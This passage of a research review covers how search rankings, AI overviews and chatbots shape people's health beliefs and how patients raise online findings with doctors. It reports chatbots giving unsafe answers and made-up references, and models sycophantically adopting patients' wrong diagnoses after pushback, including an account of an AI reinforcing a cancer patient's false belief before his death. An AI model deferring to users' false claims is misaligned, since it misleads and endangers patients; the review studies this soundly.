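Of the Cochrane reviews that White and Hassan matched to real searches, only 45.5% found that the treatment helped or might help, while 81% of search results said it helped. Search engines may have learned part of this bias from their users. White and Horvitz give three reasons for it: the web has more pages saying that treatments help, queries often contain words like "help", and ranking systems learn from what people click. They had suspected that the same feedback loop contributed to frightening results about symptoms.

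### Do people trust the top result?

Pogacar and colleagues tested whether searchers adopt a wrong claim simply because it comes first, and found a weak effect. When most results on the page were correct, accuracy was 70% if the top result was correct and 59% if the top two were wrong. When most results were wrong, accuracy was 23% either way. Overall, differences this large would arise about 16% of the time if rank had no effect on accuracy. The evidence that rank affected harmful decisions was somewhat stronger, but fell just short of statistical significance.

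White's *Belief Dynamics in Web Search*, published in 2014, reports that changing both the order and the availability of answers could shift some people's beliefs about yes-or-no medical questions. According to Pogacar and colleagues, people in White's experiment answered correctly up to 74.9% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 63.1% when it was "no". When it was "no", most results supported "no", and all of these ranked above those supporting "yes". This shows that a search engine can influence people, but it doesn't show how much of the influence comes from rank.

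Rank affects what people read. In *Exposure and Order Effects of Misinformation on Health Search Decisions* (2019), Abualsaud and Smucker examined the clicks from the 2017 experiment. When the first two results were wrong, most students opened a wrong page first. On mostly right lists, putting two wrong results first cut the average time students spent on correct pages from 87 seconds to 67. Students who spent a larger share of their time on correct information also made fewer harmful decisions. Rank may therefore influence decisions mainly by affecting which claims people see, even if they don't consider the top result more credible.

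Abualsaud and Smucker also compared the first and last pages that students opened.

| Correct decisions, % | Mostly right results | Mostly wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| First page opened was right | 71 | 29 |
| First page opened was wrong | 62 | 21 |
| Last page opened was right | 70 | 41 |
| Last page opened was wrong | 55 | 18 |
| No page opened | 45 | 14 |

Students' accuracy was 8 or 9 points lower when they read a wrong page first, and 15 to 23 points lower when they read it last. Abualsaud and Smucker interpret this as a recency effect, in which people give more weight to what they read most recently.

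*Do People Experience Cognitive Biases while Searching for Information?* (Lau and Coiera, 2007) found that the pages people opened earlier in a search influenced their answers more. Australian students used a search engine to answer health questions, such as whether vitamin C prevents colds. Lau and Coiera classed each page as pointing to the right or wrong answer according to how other students who opened it had answered. Students' final answers agreed with the first page they opened 92.4% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the middle pages and 83.8% for the last. Lau and Coiera had expected the last page to have extra influence as well as the first. They found no order effect in an earlier set of searches by 75 doctors and nurses.

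Neither study controlled the order in which people read the pages, and people choose when to stop. A student who doubts that cinnamon helps diabetes may read three pages that recommend it, find one that doesn't, and stop there because it agrees with them. The student's answer would then match the last page, but that page wouldn't have caused it. Abualsaud and Smucker acknowledge that earlier beliefs could explain their result, and the 2017 experiment didn't record them. So we don't yet know whether the first or the last page has more influence.

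### Counting the pages that agree

The number of results on each side had a much larger effect than rank. Changing the majority of results from right to wrong cut accuracy by 42 percentage points. Even students who opened no pages were affected (bottom row of the table), which means many of them must have relied on the titles and short extracts on the results page.

The size of the effect surprised the researchers, who wondered whether students had repeated the most common answer to please them or hadn't tried very hard. Ghenai, Smucker and Clarke, in *A Think-Aloud Study to Understand Factors Affecting Online Health Search* (2020), therefore asked 16 new students to say what they were thinking as they judged four of the treatments. With a researcher watching, the students took about ten minutes over each question, compared with four in the earlier experiment. They answered correctly 67%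 of the time when most of the results were right and 32% of the time when most were wrong. Taking more care seems to have made little difference, though with only 32 decisions of each kind the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Fourteen of the 16 students mentioned what most of the results said. One settled on "helps" because "the vast number were in agreement". Another trusted a doubtful website because other sites said the same thing. Only two mentioned a result's rank, although when the researchers asked afterwards, nine said it was important. Rank may influence people without their noticing, so the fact that few mentioned it is weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

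The students talked even more about whether a source was trustworthy (153 remarks) than about the majority (36). But judging sources can't easily explain why answers followed the slant, because Ghenai and colleagues drew the right and wrong results from the same pools of pages in both conditions. A student who looked only for the best source would often have found a good one on either side. Not all of the students deferred. One decided that cinnamon helps diabetes after reading that it lowered blood sugar by 18% to 29% in one study. That student had looked for a reason and found one, but didn't know what the other trials had shown.

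Going with the majority of pages is sensible if the pages are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If nine independent pages each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 73% of the time. At 40%, that falls to about 27%, and a person would do better to believe the minority. Health pages about an ineffective treatment may well be wrong more often than right, and they aren't independent if they copy one another. Some students seemed to treat the results as a poll of informed opinion, although the researchers had chosen what proportion were correct. Only one student guessed that they had manipulated the proportion.

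### Preferring what one already believed

The best evidence that people favour their existing beliefs comes from the second experiment by White and Horvitz, because equal numbers of pages said that a treatment worked and that it didn't. People who initially thought a treatment worked made 70% of their clicks on pages that agreed with them, compared with 65% for people who initially thought it didn't. In the experiment with ordinary results, people with a definite view spent about 40 seconds on a page that agreed with them and about 30 seconds on one that didn't.

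The more confident people were before searching, the less their ratings changed (a correlation of −.475). Participants were often confident when they were wrong, so their confidence was a poor reason to resist changing their ratings. Their beliefs before searching were correct for only 35.6% of the tasks, about the rate expected from guessing, and they abandoned correct beliefs as often as incorrect ones.

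Lau and Coiera also found that earlier beliefs mattered. Students who were right before searching were still right afterwards in 94.3% of searches, while those who were wrong became right in 62.2%. The researchers call this difference anchoring, because they think people who read similar evidence should reach similar conclusions whatever they believed before. That standard seems too strict, since people with good reasons for an opinion should give it some weight. The students who were right at first may also simply have understood the pages better. The results are still fairly encouraging, as most students who started with a wrong answer gave it up, and overall accuracy rose from 63% to 83%. The search engine covered medical journals and clinical guidelines, so the students probably read better material than an ordinary search would have found.

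Knowing about a treatment gave students some protection against wrong search results in Pogacar and colleagues' experiment. When most of the results were wrong, students who said they were familiar with the treatment were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. This finding is tentative because the researchers chose where to divide the two groups after seeing the data. Even the students who said they were familiar with the treatment were right no more often than students overall were without any search results.

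### Why did most searchers in other studies keep their first view?

These large swings in accuracy seem to conflict with studies in which searching hardly changed people's minds, partly because of how the researchers counted. Accuracy can fall from 43% to 23% when only one decision in five changes. That is close to the roughly 15% of people in Levine and Mehrotra's experiment who moved between a right and a wrong diagnosis. But those people moved in both directions, so their changes mostly cancelled out, whereas a slanted page pushes people in one direction and the changes add up.

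The tasks also differed in ways that would make people more or less willing to change.

| Study | What people judged | Did they give an answer first? | What the results said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Mehrotra | An illness and the care it needed | Yes | Unknown, as people ran their own searches |
| White and Horvitz, ordinary results | Whether a treatment works | Yes | Leaned towards "helps" |
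| White and Horvitz, balanced results | Whether a treatment works | Yes | Half on each side |
| Pogacar and colleagues | Whether a treatment works | No | Eight out of ten on one side |

Pogacar and colleagues deliberately didn't ask students for an answer before they searched, because changing it would have meant admitting to the experimenter that they had been wrong. In this respect their design is closer to ordinary life, where people rarely write down their opinion before searching.

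Many of their students also had no firm opinion. Without search results, 37% answered "inconclusive", and few people have strong feelings about whether traction helps back pain. People may have firmer opinions about symptoms, since most have had a cold or a stomach ache. In the study by White and Horvitz, people who began undecided were more likely to shift in either direction as they read.

The share of results that favor one answer probably matters most. If half the pages say that a treatment works, people can find support for whatever they already think, but if eight out of ten do, even someone looking for the opposite answer will keep seeing the majority view. White's *Belief Dynamics in Web Search* found both patterns. Searching usually changed beliefs only slightly, but changing the order and availability of the answers shifted some beliefs. Strong beliefs were hard to change, and showing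 people information they didn't want to hear could be counterproductive.

None of these experiments separately varied the strength of people's beliefs, the share of results on one side and whether people had to give an answer first, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Together, they suggest that people who have a firm opinion and see mixed results will mostly keep that opinion, right or wrong. People with little idea of the answer are likely to accept the one that most of the results support.

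## How far do people follow a chatbot that is wrong?

Pogacar and colleagues tested how students responded to a page of wrong search results. A chatbot usually gives one answer, so the harm depends on how often that answer is wrong and how many people accept it when it is. Researchers have measured both, but rarely in the same study.

### How often are the answers wrong?

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok) 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, half of the answers were problematic, meaning that a layperson who followed them without professional guidance could plausibly get an ineffective treatment or come to harm. HealthDay's *chatbots do not perform well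 for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) puts the share of highly problematic answers at 19.6%, or 49 of the 250. Forty of those 49 were replies to open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list. The chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats, and refused only two questions.

The researchers chose subjects where misinformation is common and worded their prompts to push the chatbots towards it. They accept that this may have inflated the share of bad answers, so the study doesn't show that half of chatbots' answers to ordinary health questions are bad. Newer versions have since replaced all five models.

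Draelos and colleagues used questions more like those patients ask when they want advice. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that the share of problematic answers in that study ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe answers from 5% for Claude to 13% for Llama and GPT-4o. GPT-4o is also long out of date.

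Audits of more recent models tend to be narrow. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers 11 answers about one wrist injury from each of four chatbots: ChatGPT 5.5, Copilot, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Perplexity. Eight answers, all from Copilot and Gemini, contained something inaccurate or misleading, but none of the 44 met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. Newer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini have since been released. In the rosacea study, between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were made up, as were between 10% and 58% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific reference for 70% of the questions.

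Current chatbots probably don't often give harmful answers to ordinary questions, but many people could still receive one. OpenAI reports that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. If each of them got one answer and 1% of answers were unsafe, 2.3 million people a week would receive unsafe advice.

### Can people tell a good answer from a bad one?

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested whether laypeople notice when an AI answer is poor. Their preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), describes three experiments with 100 people each. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors rated whether each AI answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). Based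 on these ratings, 56% of the AI answers had high accuracy and 44% had low accuracy.

In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for accurate AI answers and 50% for inaccurate ones, which is close to chance. They were fairly confident in their guesses, at about 3.9 on a five-point scale, both when they were right and when they were wrong.

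In the second, a new group rated answers without knowing where they came from.

| Average rating by laypeople | Doctor's answer | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged it valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People trusted the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers, and the small differences between the two could be due to chance. They were nearly as willing to follow an inaccurate AI answer as an accurate one.

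However, an answer could be labelled "low accuracy" even if no doctor had called it wrong. The researchers gave 3 points for a "yes", 2 for a "maybe" and 1 for a "no", and put any answer with 9 points or fewer out of 12 in the low group, which included answers with one "yes" and three "maybes". The doctors' answers were also a low standard for comparison, since some were hurried and full of typing errors, and people found them harder to understand than the AI answers. The experiment shows that laypeople had trouble telling good short answers from doubtful ones, but not that they would trust a dangerous answer as much as a careful doctor.

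### Does it matter who they think is answering?

In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues changed only the label. They told each person that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, whatever their real source. The labels made little difference to most ratings. People trusted the accurate AI answers more when these were labeled as a doctor's, but the same label didn't raise their trust in the inaccurate ones. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that attributing a poor answer to a doctor isn't enough to make people trust it more. But with only about 33 people per label, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

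Doctors seemed to care more about the source. Those who didn't know who had written the answers rated the AI's about as accurate as those written by doctors, while those who knew rated the AI's much lower. But the two groups were made up of different doctors, and those who knew had already judged the AI answers once, so knowing the source may not explain the whole difference.

If laypeople mostly ignore labels saying that an answer comes from an AI, those labels won't do much to protect them from wrong answers.

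### Rating advice and acting on it

It is easy to say you would follow advice, especially when the patient is imaginary. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues that comes closer to real behaviour. People talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships, though these are still their own accounts of what they did.

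*Directional AI Advice* provides better evidence, from hospital records. Its experiment covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. The researchers offered a chatbot to randomly chosen patients before their appointments. When antibiotics came up, the chatbot added a caution 88% of the time, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Patients offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a baseline of 23%.

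Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. If the offer affected no one else, the prescription rate among those users fell by about 4.6 ÷ 0.17 = 27 percentage points, and their rate of testing rose by about 16 points. So a single conversation can change the care that people receive, at least when they choose to have it. The figures don't show whether patients relied too much on the chatbot, because nobody judged whether each patient needed the drug or the test. Doctors also had to agree to every change, so the figures reflect their judgement as well as the patients'.

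### A wrong answer above the search results

Experiments that compare language models with ordinary search often find no difference on average. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that this average hides what happens when the model is wrong. It cites an experiment in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations became less accurate when those explanations supported a wrong answer. In another, people who answered medical questions with an AI checked facts less and did worse. In a third, on shopping, people using a language model tended to accept its first answer, even on hard tasks where that answer was often wrong.

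An AI overview at the top of search results gives the reader a single answer, as a chatbot does, but the pages that might contradict it are just below. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those pages protect people from a wrong overview. The researchers gave each of 261 adults one of three questions: whether melatonin helps with jet lag, whether traction helps low back pain, or whether antioxidants help female subfertility. Everyone could search as they liked. One group saw ordinary results. A second group also saw an AI overview, which the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer when someone asked the question directly. A third group had the same overview and a chatbot that coached them in judging sources, a remedy discussed in a later section.

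| | Links only | Wrong overview | Wrong overview and coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly, % | 65.9 | 43.2 | 52.2 |
| Opened at least one result, % | 85.2 | 64.2 | 42.4 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

The wrong overview cut accuracy by 23 percentage points, to less than people would have scored by guessing yes or no. It misled about a third of those who would otherwise have been right. People who saw it were about as confident as those who saw only links. Pogacar and colleagues needed eight wrong results out of ten to lower accuracy by 20 points. The two experiments used different comparison groups and answer options, but one wrong paragraph seems able to lower accuracy about as much as a page of mostly wrong results.

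However, people didn't accept every wrong overview. Melatonin does help with jet lag, so people in the groups with a wrong overview who asked about it directly would have read that it doesn't. About two thirds of the 85 people with this question were in those groups, yet all but nine of the 85 (89.4%) answered correctly. Most people got the answer wrong for the two treatments that don't work, where the false answer in the overview was that they do. The ordinary results leaned the same way, with about twice as many "yes" snippets as "no" snippets. A false answer probably misleads far more people when it matches what they already expect and the links underneath. The same lean towards "it helps" distorted people's judgement in the search experiments.

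Opening a result seemed to help. People who opened at least one were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none. Some of that gap has another cause, because more people opened results in the group that never saw a wrong overview. Still, the wrong overview made people less likely to open the results that might have exposed it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center analysis as evidence that real searchers who get an AI summary also click fewer links and rarely check the summary against its sources.

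Bink and colleagues made their overview wrong on purpose. Agnoli and colleagues tested how often real overviews are wrong by putting 3,611 health questions to Google over three days in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of test conversations for which doctors had written marking criteria. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of the questions. GPT-4.1, an older language model, marked the overviews against the doctors' criteria.

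Most overviews (93.4%) passed a general check for factual errors. But for 2,065 questions, the doctors had also named a specific false or potentially harmful claim that a bad answer might make, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made one (about 460 overviews, or 13% of all those marked). In one case, the doctors had warned against advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. More often, the overviews left something out. They earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and only 22% for completeness, though short summaries were bound to lose points because the criteria were written for longer chatbot replies.

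Opening the sources might have helped less than one would hope. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only about 57% of the statements they could check. When a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, the overview said to keep the child awake. None of the cited pages advised this, so a careful reader could have caught it. But overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate overall, and those without citations scored about as well as the rest. A link that supports one claim is therefore weak evidence that the whole answer is sound or complete.

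### When the AI contradicts the user

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, studied what people do when an AI disagrees with their own diagnosis. Their 81 participants each read eight descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three illnesses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A recorded voice then recommended an illness and gave a short reason, and the participants chose again. The researchers wrote the recommendations so that half disagreed with the participant's first choice.

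| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to decide | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Half the recommendations came in a warm, human-sounding voice and half in a flat, mechanical one. People found the human-sounding voice more trustworthy, but it had no detectable effect on their choices or confidence. As with the labels in Shekar and colleagues' experiment, the content of the advice mattered more than its apparent source.

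People changed their minds far more often here than in the search experiments, where most kept their first view. Much of the difference comes from counting only the cases where the chatbot disagreed with the participant. Across all the trials, participants changed their diagnosis 23.5% of the time, between the 17% Kopka and colleagues found with ChatGPT and the 27% they found with Ada. Some people who seemed stubborn in earlier studies may simply have read advice that agreed with them.

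Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see confirmation bias in the results, because agreement raised confidence by nearly a point while disagreement hardly lowered it. They argue that someone who gave equal weight to both would have moved about as far in each direction. That isn't quite right. Suppose a person is 60% sure of their first choice among three illnesses. Assume also that the AI reaches its answer independently, and that mistakes fall equally on the two wrong options. The laws of probability then give these results:

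| How accurate the person thinks the AI is | If the AI agrees | If the AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% sure | Switch, and be 67% sure of the new answer |
| 50% | 75% sure | Keep the first answer, and be 50% sure |

In the first row, the chance that the person and the AI are both right is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the chance that both have picked the same wrong illness is 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04. If they agree, the person should be 0.48 ÷ 0.52 = 92% sure. After a disagreement, people who think highly of the AI should switch and become slightly more confident, while those who don't should keep their answer and become slightly less confident, so average confidence should hardly change. The participants' confidence followed much the same pattern, rising by 0.24 points among those who switched and falling by 0.36 among those who didn't. They may have had a confirmation bias, but these results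 could have arisen without one.

The more serious problem is the assumption that the AI's agreement is independent evidence. In the experiment, the researchers had decided in advance when the AI would agree, so its agreement was worthless as evidence. People's confidence still rose by a full point when it agreed.

The experiment doesn't show how often people followed wrong advice, because the researchers had no medical training and didn't score any option as correct. The participants were also young and judged invented patients, and some took part in exchange for a slice of pizza.

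### Agreement that means nothing

Sycophancy can produce the same empty agreement in a real conversation, because users often reveal what they believe. Someone who tells a chatbot "I read that cinnamon cures diabetes" is suggesting an answer, much like someone typing a leading search query, and the chatbot may agree.

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots endorse a user's false claim. It tested five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 500 medical questions, each paired with a false claim. When the user made the claim in the first message, much like a leading search, the models endorsed it in 2.53% of trials. When the model answered correctly first and the user then objected, the rate was 6.99%. The rates were 2.01% and 5.05% when the user claimed to be a layperson, and the models agreed more often with users who claimed to be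 doctors.

On these figures, a chatbot usually detects a false premise in the opening question, so a leading question may do less harm than it did in search. Arguing with the chatbot carries more risk, and search has no real equivalent. A searcher who dislikes the results can try another query, but objecting to a page won't change its contents. Models varied widely in how often they gave way to objections, from under 1% of the time to 14%. The comparison between leading questions and objections isn't exact, since the trials with objections included only questions that the model had already answered correctly. An earlier study by Fanous and colleagues, using the same collection of questions, found the opposite pattern.

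Models seem to be more sycophantic about diagnoses than about factual questions. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 cases and had each list its five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis without adding any symptoms. On average, the models made the patient's diagnosis their leading one in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative to the correct diagnosis. Some models accepted diseases the researchers had invented, and Gemma 3, an older model, did so half the time.

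The two consumer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did better. They were then the free versions of the two most widely used chatbots. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a plausible wrong belief in 10.7% of conversations and an invented disease in 0%, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 15.7% and 2.8%. But GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about plausible wrong beliefs, so in about a quarter of them it switched to a third illness that the patient hadn't mentioned. Across the models, patients who voiced mild doubt without naming an illness got the diagnosis changed more often than most patients who named one. The models seem to be treating any objection as a sign of error, more than flattering the patient.

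Not every change made the answer worse, since many of the cases were hard enough that the first diagnosis may have been wrong too. Real patients may also give up sooner, or bring up new symptoms that ought to change the answer. Even so, it is normal for a patient to ask "are you sure?", and in most of the conversations where the model changed its diagnosis, it did so after the first objection.

Manoranjan and colleagues describe Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, who became convinced through conversations with an AI that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make him worse. In their account, the AI reinforced his belief despite evidence against it. Two doctors whose study the AI had cited told his son that the AI was wrong, but Riley still refused treatment. He relented too late and died of the cancer.

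One case can't show how often this happens, and the experiments each test only part of the process. Ping and Manoranjan and their colleagues show that models sometimes agree with false beliefs, but they used simulated patients. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues show that agreement from an AI makes people more confident, though their AI followed a script. A trial could measure both by letting patients with a mistaken idea talk to a real chatbot, then checking what they believed and did.

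### Do people trust chatbots too much?

Shekar and colleagues' title says that people overtrust AI medical advice, and the wrong overview in Bink and colleagues' experiment misled many people. But participants in two other studies relied on their advisers too little. Those in the Oxford trial often ignored relevant diagnoses that the chatbot had mentioned, and most people in Kopka and colleagues' study kept their first choice after seeing Ada's generally better advice.

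Doctors make both errors too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by nearly five to one. But when a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician took its advice only 64.3% of the time. Laypeople have less knowledge to check advice against, so it isn't surprising that they also miss some good suggestions.

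Both findings can be explained if people follow an AI equally often whether it is right or wrong. If they follow it in 46% of disagreements, as they did in the voice experiment, they will accept 46% of its wrong advice and reject 54% of its right advice. An experimenter who tests them only with wrong answers will report overtrust, and one who tests them only with right answers will report that people ignore good advice. Both have found that people are poor at telling which advice to follow, but neither has measured how much people trust chatbots in general. Making everyone more sceptical would lead them to accept less wrong advice but also to reject more right advice.

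Overreliance seems most likely when the AI gives a single clear verdict on a question the user knows little about, particularly if it is the answer they hoped for or expected. An AI overview that wrongly says antioxidants help fertility meets all of these conditions. The user has no obvious reason to look further, and the same claim may well appear on the pages linked below it.

Underreliance seems most likely when the right answer is one of several suggestions the user must choose between. Participants in the Oxford trial faced this problem, since most of the chatbots' suggestions were wrong. Underreliance is probably also worse when users have already settled on an answer or when the advice contradicts what they believe. Nobody has varied these conditions separately in one experiment, so it isn't clear which matters most.

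Both errors could occur in the same conversation. A chatbot might correctly list gallstones among three possible causes of a pain, and the user might dismiss that possibility because they have already decided that the pain comes from stress. If the user then says so and the chatbot agrees, the user will follow bad advice after ignoring good advice, and will probably feel surer than before that stress is the cause.

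## What happens between patients and clinicians when patients bring outside advice?

A doctor can correct a mistaken belief that a patient got from a search engine or a chatbot, but only if the patient makes an appointment and mentions the belief. Researchers have been asking for about twenty years why many people who look up their symptoms don't tell their doctors what they found, and surveys of chatbot users are starting to get similar answers.

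### What searching did to the relationship

In *Internet Health Information Seeking and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Tan and Goonawardene (2017) reviewed 18 studies published between 2003 and 2015, all based on surveys, interviews or both. They concluded that searching could improve the relationship between patients and doctors, depending on whether patients discussed what they had found and how good the relationship already was.

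Few patients thought that searching had harmed their relationship with their doctor. In an Australian survey of 109 people newly diagnosed with cancer, 24% said it had improved the relationship, 8% said it had made it worse, and 40% said it had made no difference. In an Italian survey, 13.4% reported a good effect and 8.1% a bad one. In a Saudi survey, 71.7% reported a good effect, but the question went only to searchers who had discussed their findings with their doctor, which only a quarter of the Italian searchers had done.

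In a 2008 study of 120 US rheumatology patients, Hay and colleagues also found that both patients and doctors were significantly more satisfied with appointments in which they discussed information the patient had found, even if the patient didn't say it came from the internet.

The doctor's reaction mattered too. In 2003, Murray and colleagues surveyed 3,209 US adults by telephone. Most of those who took information to a doctor felt more confident and in control as a result. But when the doctor seemed threatened, 49% of patients were seriously dissatisfied with the consultation, although only 4% thought the relationship had got worse.

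None of this proves that discussion makes people more satisfied. The studies mostly recorded what people said at one point in time, and patients probably speak more freely to a doctor they already like. Schrank and colleagues interviewed 26 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder. Those on good terms with their doctor mostly thought the doctor had reacted well, even when the doctor was evasive or openly criticised their searching. A good relationship may therefore lead to both discussion and satisfaction.

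Some discussions turned into open conflict. Sommerhalder and colleagues interviewed 32 patients and 20 doctors in Switzerland and heard of long arguments over what online information meant. Some patients valued this information above the doctor's opinion and ignored the doctor's expertise. In Australia, men with prostate cancer told Broom that some specialists discouraged questions based on internet research and treated men who asked such questions as problem patients. Tan and Goonawardene report that such resistance from doctors left patients more anxious, confused and frustrated.

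Few US doctors thought that patients' use of internet information harmed the doctor-patient relationship. For *The Impact of Health Information on the Internet on Health Care*, Murray, Lo and colleagues (2003) surveyed 1,050 US doctors, 85% of whom had seen a patient bring internet information to a visit. *Are Physicians Ready for Patients With Internet-Based Health Information?* reports that 38% of the doctors in that survey thought patients' use of such information helped the relationship, 54% saw no effect, and 8% thought it did harm because doctors felt challenged. South Korean doctors were less positive. In a survey of 493, cited in *Physician Perspectives on Internet-Informed Patients*, 16.6% thought that discussing internet information helped the relationship and 25.6% thought it did harm.

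### Why patients kept quiet

*Patient Perspectives on Online Health Information and Communication With Doctors* (Silver, 2015) reports interviews with 56 people aged 50 or over in Toronto. All had a regular doctor and regularly used the internet to identify or treat health problems, but 14 had never told a doctor about it. Cost was unlikely to be the reason, because public insurance covers visits to the doctor there. Some feared embarrassment or thought the doctor wouldn't want to hear about it, while others saw no need to mention it or forgot.

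Six of the 14 people who had not talked to a doctor about their searching worried that it could upset their doctor, compared with 9 of the 42 who had. Six of the 14 said they could end up feeling worse after looking up a health problem, compared with 3 of the 42. These numbers are tiny, but if the pattern holds more generally, the people most frightened by searching are also the least likely to talk about it with a doctor who might reassure them.

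Some patients stay silent for reasons other than fear. *Online health information–seeking behavior by endocrinology patients* reports on 117 people who had searched and said nothing about it at their appointment. Two thirds said this was because the doctor was thorough, and only four said they hadn't wanted to seem to challenge the doctor. If the doctor has already dealt with everything the patient read, there is nothing left to correct. Silver's interviews may have produced different answers partly because Silver asked what might be stopping people who had never told a doctor about their searches.

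Patients can also raise what they found without admitting that they searched. In several studies in Tan and Goonawardene's review, patients did this by asking questions based on their reading or suggesting a diagnosis. The doctor can still correct a mistaken idea in these cases. Other patients silently compared the doctor's advice with what they had read. If the two conflicted, they had to decide by themselves which to believe.

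### What happened in real consultations

Because interviews depend on memory and on what people are willing to admit, a British team filmed 281 consultations with ten GPs in London and the southeast of England. Beforehand, 79 of the patients (28%) reported having looked up their problem online. The internet came up explicitly in only 19 consultations, according to *Patients’ use of the internet to negotiate about treatment*. At least three quarters of the patients who had searched therefore didn't mention it.

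Patients who did mention their online searches did so carefully. One mother, worried that her child had diabetes, said she knew she shouldn't, but she had been googling. The doctor laughed and told her not to google, but then acknowledged that a parent would want to know and asked about diabetes in the family.

Another patient, recovering from a kidney infection, said her symptoms seemed to match a kidney problem she had read about online. The doctor replied only that they needed her test results. A few minutes later she raised the concern again, this time naming kidney disease. The doctor pointed to a test result on the screen and told her her kidney function was perfect. If she had taken the first reply as a dismissal and dropped the subject, she would probably have gone home still afraid.

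Stevenson, Seguin and colleagues (2021), in *Combining patient talk about internet use during primary care consultations*, compared these recordings to interviews with 28 of the patients. They explain the patients' caution by a "double-bind" that Bloor and Horobin described in 1975, in which patients are supposed to know enough to judge whether they need a doctor but then defer once they are in the room. One woman with ear pain told her doctor about the remedies she had looked up and tried because she didn't want the doctor to think she had come without doing anything about it herself.

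Another patient thought that talking about the internet didn't fit how a conversation with a GP was supposed to go. *Patients’ enduring concerns about discussing internet use in general practice consultations* (Cuteanu, Seguin and colleagues, 2021), which analyses the same interviews, suggests that GPs should ask patients, without judgement, whether they have looked the problem up. Silver's participants also found it easier to talk about their searching when the doctor asked, or when a relative was in the room.

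Concealment by patients and dismissal by doctors can reinforce each other. A patient who mentions something they read and gets a curt reply may say nothing next time, which leaves the doctor no chance to correct a mistake. Some patients in Tan and Goonawardene's review watched how their doctor behaved before deciding whether to mention what they had read. If many patients do this, doctors will hear about searching mainly from people who are very worried or determined to argue, and may come to think that searching makes patients difficult.

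### Do chatbot users still see a clinician?

In KFF's March 2026 poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had used it for mental health advice. Silver cites an earlier US survey in which about half of the people who had tried to diagnose a condition online later saw a medical professional. The questions differed, but these figures give no sign that chatbots keep more people away from doctors than search engines did.

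Young adults follow up with a doctor less often. In the KFF poll, 36% of adults under 30 had used AI for physical health, including 21% who didn't see a doctor afterwards, so only about four in ten young users followed up. The poll didn't measure how ill people were, and many of those who didn't follow up may have had nothing seriously wrong.

Using a chatbot can lead people to book a medical visit sooner or to skip one. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, surveyed 1,044 adults in Poland, of whom 519 had used AI before a medical visit. Of those who had, 52.2% said they had booked a visit sooner after using AI, and 27.7% said they had at some time given up a visit because the AI suggested they didn't need one. The researchers recruited mainly through Instagram, so their sample was much younger than the Polish population and probably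 more enthusiastic about AI. They also couldn't tell which visits were necessary.

### Do they tell the clinician?

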